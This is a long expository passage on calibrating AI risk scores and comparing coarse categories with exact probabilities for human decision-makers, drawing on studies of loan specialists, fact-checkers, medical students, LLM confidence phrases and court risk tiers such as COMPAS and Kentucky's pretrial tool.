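Later work has mostly refined how to choose the number of bins. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that the squared calibration error of histogram binning shrinks roughly as K log(n/K)/n for K bins and n cases. By that formula, with 1,000 cases, 100 bins would have about nine times the squared calibration error of five bins. The paper recommends choosing K by testing different values on held-out data, because too few bins make the predictions less useful.

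Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives an upper limit on the number of bins. The formula applies to models that predict a full distribution for a continuous quantity, such as how long a patient will stay, so it doesn't transfer directly to a yes-or-no risk. The auditor records where each actual outcome fell in its predicted distribution. If the model is calibrated, these positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The largest useful number of bins is

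N = n²ε⁴/(8z²)

where ε is the size of the error the auditor wants to detect and z depends on how often the test may be wrong. Kipnis's example has 5,000 cases, an ε of 0.127 and a z of 1.645, which allows false alarms and misses to total 10%. The limit is 303 bins. With 1,000 cases, the same formula allows only 12. The error in the example swings up and down 50 times across the scale, so 12 bins would average nearly all of it away. An auditor with 1,000 cases would probably miss it.

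Other researchers have abandoned bins. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) leaves binning methods out of its review, partly because they are biased, and covers alternatives such as kernel methods, which give more weight to pairs of cases with similar scores. These methods avoid arbitrary cut points, but with limited data they must still pool similar cases, so they can also miss errors that alternate over a narrow range of scores.

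An auditor may not even need to see the scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) considers an auditor who can learn only whether a hidden score exceeds a chosen threshold. The auditor divides the cases into groups and uses a different threshold for each. Subtracting the result for "above 0.4" from the result for "above 0.2" isolates the cases in between, and the auditor treats their scores as 0.3, the midpoint. A hospital could therefore run a binned test even if its vendor refused to release scores, as long as the vendor let it change the threshold. Like other binned tests, this one would miss errors within a bin.

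### Right on average and wrong for everyone

Grouping loss, which arises when people with different risks share one number, affects exact scores as well as categories. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer model that assigns a group of people a risk of 0.60. Suppose 60 of 100 people in the group have cancer, so the score is calibrated. The group could still contain 50 people who all have cancer and 50 others, only ten of whom have it. The score would then be 0.40 too low for the first half and 0.40 too high for the second. Its expected Brier score is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, while giving the halves separate scores of 1.00 and 0.20 would reduce that to 0.08. The difference of 0.16 is the grouping loss.

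Asking for the exact score would not help here, since all 100 people have the same one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, under the Brier score, a category's grouping loss equals the grouping loss already present in the exact scores plus the variance of the calibrated scores inside the category. Asking for exact scores removes only the variance. The remaining loss comes from differences between people that the model's score does not reflect.

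Nobody knows each person's true risk, so the loss is hard to measure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for it. Within each score bin, they split the cases into regions by their activations in the network's second-to-last layer, then check on separate cases whether the model is right more often in some regions than others. They correct the result for chance and the width of the bins.

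They applied this to 15 image classifiers, using paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt's confidence was right on average, but it was still strongly overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary test images. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with evidence of grouping loss only on topics it had not seen in training. A hospital therefore has most reason to check for grouping loss when its patients differ from those in the training data.

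In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. Suppose the two halves of the cancer example are people with and without a certain gene variant. A score of 0.60 is then miscalibrated for both groups. To correct this, the researchers' algorithm divides the scores into narrow bins and compares the scores with the event rate for each combination of group and bin. It adjusts the scores where the difference is too large, and repeats this until every combination is within a set tolerance. In this example, it would move carriers' scores towards 1.00 and everyone else's towards 0.20.

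Multicalibration covers only the groups specified, and checking it removes much of the statistical advantage of coarse bins. With 1,000 cases, five bins and ten equal groups that don't overlap, each combination of bin and group has 20 cases and a standard error of about 11 points at a 50% rate. That standard error is closer to the 100-bin test's than to the five-bin test's.

### Calibrated confidence that a doctor cannot use

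Even if an AI's probabilities are calibrated, a doctor may be unable to combine them well with her own assessment of the patient. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this with a construction in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The following table illustrates the construction with invented numbers. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and shows how many of them would benefit from treatment.

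| Doctor's own confidence | AI gives 40% | AI gives 50% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients it scores at 40% would benefit. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the benefit rate rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as confidence increases. If treating a patient who wouldn't benefit is as bad as not treating one who would, the best policy is to treat the three groups in which 80 patients would benefit. This gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients.

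But that policy is strange, because when the AI gives 50%, the doctor must treat patients when their own confidence is medium and refuse when it is high. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as their own or the AI's confidence rises can get at most 420 decisions right, which is still better than the 360 that either would get right alone. An ideal reasoner could use the table to reach 480, so the argument depends on the assumption that real people would not discover or follow such a rule.

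Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further requirement, called human alignment, that the actual rate should never fall when the doctor's confidence or the AI's confidence rises. Under perfect alignment, some policy that a doctor could naturally follow is also the best one, and small violations make decisions only slightly worse. Multicalibration within each level of the doctor's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the table, the AI would then give 20% or 80% in every cell, and a doctor who followed it would get 480 decisions right. The AI needs the doctor's confidence as an input before it gives its own, so the ward would have to record the doctor's view first.

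To check the theory, the researchers analyzed 15,063 predictions that 471 people made before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The tasks were dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, regardless of how confident they had been at first, which supports the theory's assumption about behavior. Alignment was best in the city task, the only one in which people with AI help did better than the AI alone. Because the tasks differ in many other ways, the researchers advised caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

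*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile they could only partly see, with help from AIs whose confidence was more or less aligned with theirs. Better alignment was associated with better decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data from the 703 participants, describes a group whose AI the researchers had adjusted for alignment using data from an earlier group with the same cards. That adjustment also improved decisions. A card game leaves out most of what makes a doctor's judgment hard to model, but it separates alignment from the difficulty of the task.

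### Does "very likely" mean very likely?

Language models often state their confidence in words such as "likely", which act as categories without defined cut points. Readers may not be able to recover the model's confidence from these words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 75–78% of the time. The same was true of readers' estimates only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

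Three coarse phrases narrowed this gap. The researchers also generated explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and analyzed only the responses whose phrase matched the model's internal probability. Readers' confidence in these responses was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most readers lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they distrusted.

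*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore infer a lower risk than the model assigns to the word. The human figures come from much older studies, so some of the gap could reflect a change in how people use these words.

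They also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was off by 27.7, which is worse than the average error of 25 it would get by always answering 50.

Results for GPT-4o, one of the models that Petridis and colleagues tested, suggest that a model can interpret confidence phrases consistently and sensibly but still misuse them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-4o's answers to science questions and calculated which value for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was correct. The value for "almost certain" was 0.68, against 0.92 for human readers, and for "very likely" it was 0.36, against 0.85. "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", with a value of 0.71. These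 values are fitted weights rather than accuracy rates, and some may rest on few examples. The value for "likely", for instance, was exactly zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, reading GPT-4o's phrases as people would was worse than chance at identifying the correct answers.

Stated confidence can be even further off in small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that answered only 16–29% of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. For one of them, Gemma 3 4B, the ECE was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for the internal probabilities, so the internal probabilities would be a better guide for an overseer but still a poor one.

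One remedy is to fit separate values to each model's phrases, as Duan and colleagues do. Their fitted values predicted correctness better than the human readings did, and carried over reasonably well from one model to another. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains models to use phrases as people understand them. It assigns phrases to ranges of model confidence based on the average meanings people attach to 35 common expressions. Readers can then keep their usual understanding of the words, and an auditor can test whether the model's usage matches it. If readers take "very likely" to mean 85%, the auditor can collect 200 answers containing the phrase and count how many are correct, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

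## Do people decide better with a category or with the full score?

An ideal reasoner does at least as well with an exact score as with a category computed from it, by Blackwell's theorem. Experiments with people have produced mixed results. Loan specialists made better decisions with a yes-or-no signal than with the exact score, while people who checked facts did equally well with three levels and with the full range. An experiment with medical students suggests that which format works better also depends on whether the AI is right.

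### A yes-or-no signal for loan specialists

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 people in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience in lending. They read simplified versions of real loan applications, with details such as income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores, and approved or refused each application. They earned ten cents for every correct decision, which meant approving an applicant who had repaid on time or refusing one who had not.

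In most conditions they also had help from an AI model trained on data about 300,000 applicants. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.79, which means it had a 79% chance of scoring a randomly chosen applicant who repaid above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dreyfuss and Hoong converted the model's scores into probabilities, so a score of 60 meant a 60% chance of repayment.

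Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In the three yes-or-no conditions, the screen showed only whether the score was above the cut point.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact probability | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
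| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, so the specialists barely beat that rule without AI. Seeing the exact probability did not clearly improve their decisions, and the cuts at 30 and 70 did no better than the exact probability. The cut at 50 beat the exact probability by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. That advantage shrinks to 2.9 points in an analysis that accounts for some applications being harder than others. The advantage is probably real but could be small.

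Someone who used the exact scores perfectly would have been right 82% of the time. Both kinds of correct decision earned the same reward, so that person would approve every applicant who scored above 50 and refuse the rest. The signal with a cut at 50 keeps all the information this rule needs, so a specialist who always followed it would also have been right 82% of the time. The specialists fell eight points short because they sometimes overrode the signal.

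They also decided about three seconds (7%) faster per application with this signal than with the exact probability. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked what help they would prefer, 69 chose the probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI at all. Many of them wanted a cut point above 50, perhaps because lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. An institution that let its staff choose the cut point might therefore end up with a worse one.

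### How pooling corrects a person who underweights the AI

The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the applications. The model had access to every detail they saw, and among applicants with the same score, the specialists' estimates did not help predict who would repay. A hypothetical example of a loan officer shows how a coarser signal can correct this overweighting.

Suppose the officer estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, moves her estimate one third of the way towards the AI's score, and approves if the result is above 50%. She should instead adopt the AI's score outright. If her own estimate is 40% and the AI's score is 60%, she ends up at 46.7% and refuses, although 60% of applicants with that score repay.

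Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above 50 average 75. She moves her estimate one third of the way from 40% to 75%, reaching 51.7%, and approves. Grouping the score of 60 with higher scores raises her estimate enough to change her decision. She would have approved an applicant with a score of 95 either way.

The cut point determines both what the signal recommends and how strongly. The table shows whom this officer and a more optimistic colleague, whose estimate is 60%, would approve under each format. The last column gives their average accuracy. The best possible accuracy is 75%, which requires approving everyone who scores above 50.

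| What they see | Officer at 40% approves | Colleague at 60% approves | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | scores above 70 | scores above 30 | 71% |
| Cut at 30 | no one | scores above 30 | 60.5% |
| Cut at 50 | scores above 50 | scores above 50 | 75% |
| Cut at 70 | scores above 70 | everyone | 60.5% |

With a cut at 30, "above 30" implies an average score of only 65. That moves the officer from 40% to 48.3%, so she refuses everyone. With a cut at 70, "below 70" is too weak a warning for her colleague, who approves everyone.

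Pooling can also reduce accuracy. An officer whose own estimate is 30% would approve applicants scoring above 90 if she saw exact scores. If she is told only that a score is above 50, her estimate rises to just 45%, so she refuses everyone and her accuracy falls from 59% to 50%. Whether a pooled signal helps overall depends on how many people hold views weak enough for it to change their decisions.

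The specialists behaved much like the invented officers. With the cut at 50, they tended to follow the signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and to rely on their own judgment otherwise. The gain came mainly from approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused. Most specialists approved an applicant whenever their final stated estimate was above 50%. This suggests their difficulty was in combining the score with their own view rather than in turning a probability into a decision.

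Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows a biased person's own estimate, some yes-or-no signal always beats the exact score. Designers rarely know this estimate. When they don't, the best single cut point is close to the score at which someone who had only the AI's score would start to act. This result requires that moving the cut point slightly hardly changes who follows the signal, and that those who follow it are typical of the whole group. In the experiment, that score was 50 because both kinds of error were equally bad. A lender who loses more from a default than from refusing a good applicant would need a higher cut point.

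The benefit varied between people. Men and women did about equally well without AI, but replacing the exact probability with the signal at 50 improved men's accuracy by 4.8 points and women's by 1.4. Specialists who gave algorithms too little weight in a separate test also gained more from the coarser signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from each person's past decisions that 45% of specialists would do better with a cut at 30 or 70, and that giving everyone their own best cut would add another 2.5 points. These are model predictions that they did not test on new decisions in their 2025 paper.

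### Safe and lossless categories

Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives general conditions under which coarsening can fully correct for a reader's bias. The categories must be "safe", meaning that the reader takes the best action in each one despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning that they keep everything in the original information that would help an unbiased reader decide.

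Exact scores are lossless but not safe for the officer at 40%, because she refuses good applicants who score between 50 and 70. The cut at 70 is safe for her, since refusing everyone below 70 is the best response to a category whose average score is 35. But it is not lossless, because that category mixes people she should approve with people she should refuse. The cut at 50 is both lossless and safe for her and her colleague. It is not safe for the officer at 30%, who refuses applicants even when their category is "above 50".

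A decision-maker's private information makes a lossless category harder to find because it can move the score at which acting becomes worthwhile into the middle of a category. For example, an unbiased loan officer who hears that an applicant's employer has just closed might approve only scores above 80. Knowing that the applicant scored "above 50" would then not be enough for her to decide.

The loan specialists had no such information, so a cut at 50 was lossless for all of them. A bank whose staff interview applicants might need more categories or the exact score.

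Braghieri also proves that biased reasoning is hardest to correct by coarsening in the decisions where an ideal reasoner would benefit most from information. A bank or hospital therefore can't assume that a method that helps with routine cases will work as well for these decisions.

### Measuring how people respond to a score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studied a task in which people did have information of their own. Its method is based on a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. If V(0.5) is 0.62, people are right 62% of the time when the AI gives a statement a 50% chance of being true.

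The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It must not depend on the wording, or on whether a stated 0.7 represents a single score of 0.7 or an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.9. If this assumption holds, a designer can measure V once, using exact scores, and then predict people's accuracy with any honest coarsening. Each category replaces a group of scores with their average, so people's accuracy in that category is V at that average.

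The shape of V determines whether coarsening helps. A curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, as with a bowl. When V is convex, showing people the full score gives average accuracy at least as high as any coarser scheme. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people were right 73% of the time when they saw an AI probability of 0.24, 64% when they saw 0.57 and 79% when they saw 0.81. Suppose 42% of the statements in a group have a probability of 0.24 and the other 58% have 0.81. If people see these separate probabilities, they classify about 76% of the statements correctly. If they see only the group's average, 0.57, they classify 64% correctly.

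V need not be convex. For the invented officer at 40%, accuracy falls from 50% to 30% as the exact score rises from 50 to 70, because she keeps refusing applicants who are increasingly likely to repay. It jumps to 70% when she starts approving them. Across scores above 50, her accuracy averages 67% with exact scores and 75% with the pooled signal. In a larger group, people with different opinions change their minds at different scores, so the average curve can be much smoother than any one person's. Pooling that helps some people may hurt others.

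Agarwal and colleagues describe two other patterns that would favor coarsening. Merging the extreme scores can help if people underweight the AI most when it is very confident, and merging the moderate scores can help if more informative scores make people stop looking for their own evidence.

### Three levels against the full range

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% were. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, and it had no internet access.

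First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's exact probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, but worse when it was confident, with a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69. The estimated curve of their accuracy against the AI's probability was close to convex, which implied that showing categories instead of the exact probability would not help.

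A new group then made 80,000 judgments under five designs:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI; people knew only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| Exact probability | 72.3% |
| Three-level "stoplight" signal | 72.5% |
| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest with its exact probability | 74.9% |

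The difference between the stoplight and the exact probability could easily be due to chance. Three levels were enough because V, people's accuracy at each score, consisted roughly of three straight sections. Where V is straight, people's average accuracy over several scores equals their accuracy at the average score, so merging those scores into one level doesn't lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues placed the cut points at 0.40 and 0.68, close to where the sections meet.

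Despite the name, participants saw numbers rather than colored lights. The screen showed the average for each category, which was 0.24 for AI probabilities below 0.40, 0.57 for the middle category and 0.81 for the top one. Agarwal and colleagues used numbers so that the wording or color of a signal would not affect the results. People decided almost as well with these averages as with the full score, but the experiment does not show how they would respond to "green", which one reader might take to mean 70% and another 95%.

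The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people without AI, who did better than the predicted 67.3%. Statements on which the AI was confident were probably also easier for people, which V does not account for, so the assumption behind V is not exactly true. The method also predicted that people would do slightly better with the exact probability than with the stoplight, but they did not. It correctly predicted which designs would clearly differ and which would do about equally well.

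### Why coarsening helped in one experiment and not the other

Participants in both experiments gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinions, so this bias alone can't explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues traced the bias mainly to overconfidence. When people were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. They estimated that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1.

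Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of radiologists, which found nearly the opposite. The radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 of its proper weight and the AI's only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The loan specialists' results are consistent with this, since those who most neglected algorithms gained most from the coarser signal, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

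Private information is a more plausible explanation. People's unaided assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones), so people knew or found much that the AI did not. When the AI gave 0.5, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. Every step toward making the loan specialists follow the AI improved their decisions on average, whereas the same steps could make the fact-checkers discard useful information of their own.

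Effort made little difference to the comparison between categories and full scores. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5, so confident scores discouraged checking. But the effect on the quality of people's own information was small, and coarsening did not reverse it. People spent almost exactly as long on each statement with three levels as with exact probabilities, and they were equally likely to consult outside sources. If people in another job stopped checking altogether when they saw a confident score, a coarser signal might help in a way this experiment could not detect.

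The two studies also tested different signals. The fact-checkers' signal had three levels, including a middle one for uncertain statements, where people had most to contribute. A single cut at 0.5 would have put AI probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 in the same category, so people would not have known where to concentrate their effort. Agarwal and colleagues did not include a two-level signal in their second stage, so the loan specialists' result has still not been tested directly in a task where people have private information.

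They did, however, calculate which design would be best if the designer had a different aim. Full disclosure was best for making correct classifications when people had the final say. A yes-or-no signal like the one in the loan experiment was best for getting people to follow the AI.

### Following the AI and catching its mistakes

The main objection to using the loan experiment as evidence about oversight is that the specialists improved by following the AI more often, and they had no information that the AI lacked. We can therefore learn little from their gain about whether a category helps people notice when an AI is wrong.

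The format that produces more accurate decisions overall can also lead people to catch fewer of the AI's errors, as a rough calculation shows. The AI's probability fell on the correct side of 50% for 82% of applicants and on the wrong side for 18%. Suppose the specialists overrode it equally often in both groups. Their accuracy of 69.8% with the exact probability then implies that they overrode it 19% of the time, and their accuracy of 73.8% with the yes-or-no signal implies 13%. They would therefore have corrected 19% of the AI's errors with the exact probability but only 13% with the signal.

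The specialists probably overrode the AI more often when its score was near 50, where it is most often wrong, so these figures are only an illustration. But if a signal makes people follow an AI more often without helping them tell when it is wrong, they will catch fewer of its errors. That trade-off can be good when a nurse has to act immediately and has nothing to add to the score, but it is bad when a doctor is there to check the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that they are running further experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant.

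The fact-checking experiment gives some evidence that people can correct an AI. The best design was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. People produced this gain on cases where the AI was uncertain, but when it was confident, they made more mistakes than they corrected.

As models improve, following them every time looks more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues combined their original V curve with new probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. They predicted that people who saw its exact probabilities and made every final decision would be right only 83.0% of the time. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which the model was least sure, predicted accuracy would rise to 86.7%, 0.3 points above the model alone. On these figures, a signal that made people follow the model every time would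 raise their accuracy by 3.4 points, but they would catch none of its mistakes.

The experiment with medical students is more useful because it reports separate results for right and wrong advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each and asked them which of five drugs to prescribe. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their answers. The AI was right in 73% of cases, while the students had averaged 62% in an earlier test on similar questions.

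Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. Some students saw a single recommendation, such as "medication B". Others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Half of each group also read the AI's explanation. The table shows the average final probability that students gave to the correct drug.

| Format of the advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
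|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two choices with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, students were about equally accurate overall with single recommendations and with probabilities. But compared with recommendations, probabilities lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 7.8 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either format, but probabilities are the better choice if the goal is to help students resist bad advice. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the study, also reports that single recommendations changed students' beliefs more than probabilities did.

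The probabilities may not explain all of the benefit, because this format also included a second drug, which must sometimes have been correct when the AI's first choice was wrong. Students who simply copied the AI's percentages would then have given the correct drug some probability without doubting the AI at all. A cleaner test would name the same drugs in both formats and vary only whether the percentages appear.

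Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The net gain was 3.3 points because the AI was usually right. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers who treat a persuasive explanation as a sign of accuracy will trust both kinds of answer.

Explanations for wrong advice lowered accuracy more when the AI gave probabilities (6.6 points) than when it gave a single recommendation (3.1 points, which could be due to chance). Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students from persuasive but wrong explanations. They also used how far each student's answer moved to calculate how accurate the student must have believed the AI to be. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, 76% of responses to a single recommendation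 implied too much trust, compared with 64% of responses to probabilities. With explanations, the figures were 77% and 76%, so probabilities had almost no advantage.

Students who had favored the right drug before they saw wrong advice most needed to resist the advice. Afterwards, they gave the right drug an average probability of 36% if the advice came without an explanation and 21% if it came with one.

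## Do risk tiers help judges and caseworkers catch a tool's mistakes?

Courts and child-welfare agencies have used risk tiers for years, so researchers can study real decisions there. None of the main studies randomly gave some officials a tier and others the exact score, but they record how officials responded to coarse scores. In one county, a technical fault caused the tool to show caseworkers wrong scores, and they often departed from them, probably because they had other information about the families. Judges changed some decisions when they received tiers or short scales, but there is little sign that they became better at telling when the tool was wrong.

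### From a raw score to "low", "medium" or "high"

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Its model computes a raw score, which the software converts into a decile from 1 to 10. The vendor, Northpointe, labels deciles 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC* follows the scores of about 6,200 people in Broward County, Florida, through these steps. Here are four of them:

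| Raw score | Decile | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| −2.78 | 1 | low |
| −0.76 | 3 | low |
| −0.66 | 4 | low |
| −0.16 | 6 | medium |

The people at −2.78 and −0.66 have the same label even though their scores are 2.12 points apart, while the people at −0.66 and −0.16 are half a point apart and have different labels. The cut point is between −0.66 and −0.16. If it is at −0.40, a defendant at −0.41 is "low" and one at −0.39 is "medium".

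In the same analysis, the AUC for reoffending, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk, was 0.725 for raw scores, 0.714 for deciles and 0.678 for tiers. The tiers lost about a fifth of the raw score's advantage over guessing (0.5), and the deciles only a twentieth. A vendor's AUC for raw scores or deciles therefore overstates the accuracy for a judge who sees only tiers. In a simulation of a similar model, the AUC was 0.676 without grouping, 0.652 with three equal groups and 0.666 with five, so using five tiers instead of three would recover over half of the loss.

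A COMPAS tier also has no fixed probability of reoffending. According to the court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, COMPAS compares a person with a similar group rather than predicting how likely that particular person is to reoffend. "High" therefore means roughly the top 30% of a comparison group, and the same people would still be "high" if reoffending halved throughout that group.

Elsewhere, public officials set the cut points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions, scores defendants the same way everywhere. But *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local courts, public defenders and prosecutors together choose which recommendation follows from each combination of scores. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

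### The warnings that Loomis required

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that using COMPAS at his sentencing violated his right to due process. COMPAS had rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the tool if they observed certain limits and cautions (FindLaw; California Courts, 2024).

Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* quotes the warnings that must accompany COMPAS scores in a presentence report:

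- The vendor has treated the tool as proprietary, which prevents disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

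The report must also explain that the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Partnership on AI considers these warnings insufficient because judges may stop noticing text that appears in every report, and because the text doesn't explain how it should affect their reading of a score. All the warnings concern the tool in general, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants doesn't learn whether it overrated a particular defendant, or by how much. The warnings also don't require the report to state how close the defendant was to a cut point.

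### Kentucky judges and the word "moderate"

Kentucky's former tool is easier to study because its formula is public. From March 2011 to mid-2013, court officers answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 were "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". The officer telephoned a judge and reported the level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes whether the defendant would have to pay for release.

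Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reconstructed the points behind about 131,000 of these decisions. Between 5 and 6 points, where the label changed to "moderate", the chance of release without money bail dropped by 9.9 percentage points. Defendants on either side had nearly the same score and, by then, the same official recommendation, so the label is the likely cause. Yet judges were about equally lenient towards "moderate" defendants with 6 points and those with 13, so they seem not to have recovered the detail that the label removed. Albright suggests that judges could recognize the lowest-risk defendants because their records contained almost nothing to discuss, but found it harder to distinguish people with several risk factors.

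In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated "low" or "moderate". Those ratings covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only about 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched existing practice would have stopped at 3 points instead of 13. The legislature used the cutoff to push judges towards leniency, which is a legitimate use of a category but has little to do with accuracy.

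The recommendation affected decisions separately from the label. Before the law, defendants just below the cut point between "moderate" and "high" were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points of that increase to the recommendation, after allowing for the possibility that some judges ignored the levels until the law made them mandatory. Because 16% of defendants just above the cut point avoided money bail, this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

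Judges also became more lenient towards people who were obviously low risk. Among defendants with only a misdemeanor charge and no points, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Judges can hardly have learned anything new about these people from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, tying a category to an official action can weaken a judge's incentive to act on a suspicion that the tool is wrong.

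Judges still often overrode the recommendation, and to do so they only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. But frequent overrides do not show that judges were catching errors. In a presentation of earlier results, Albright reported that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Those extra overrides corrected mistakes only if the judges had relevant information that the score lacked.

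### A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment

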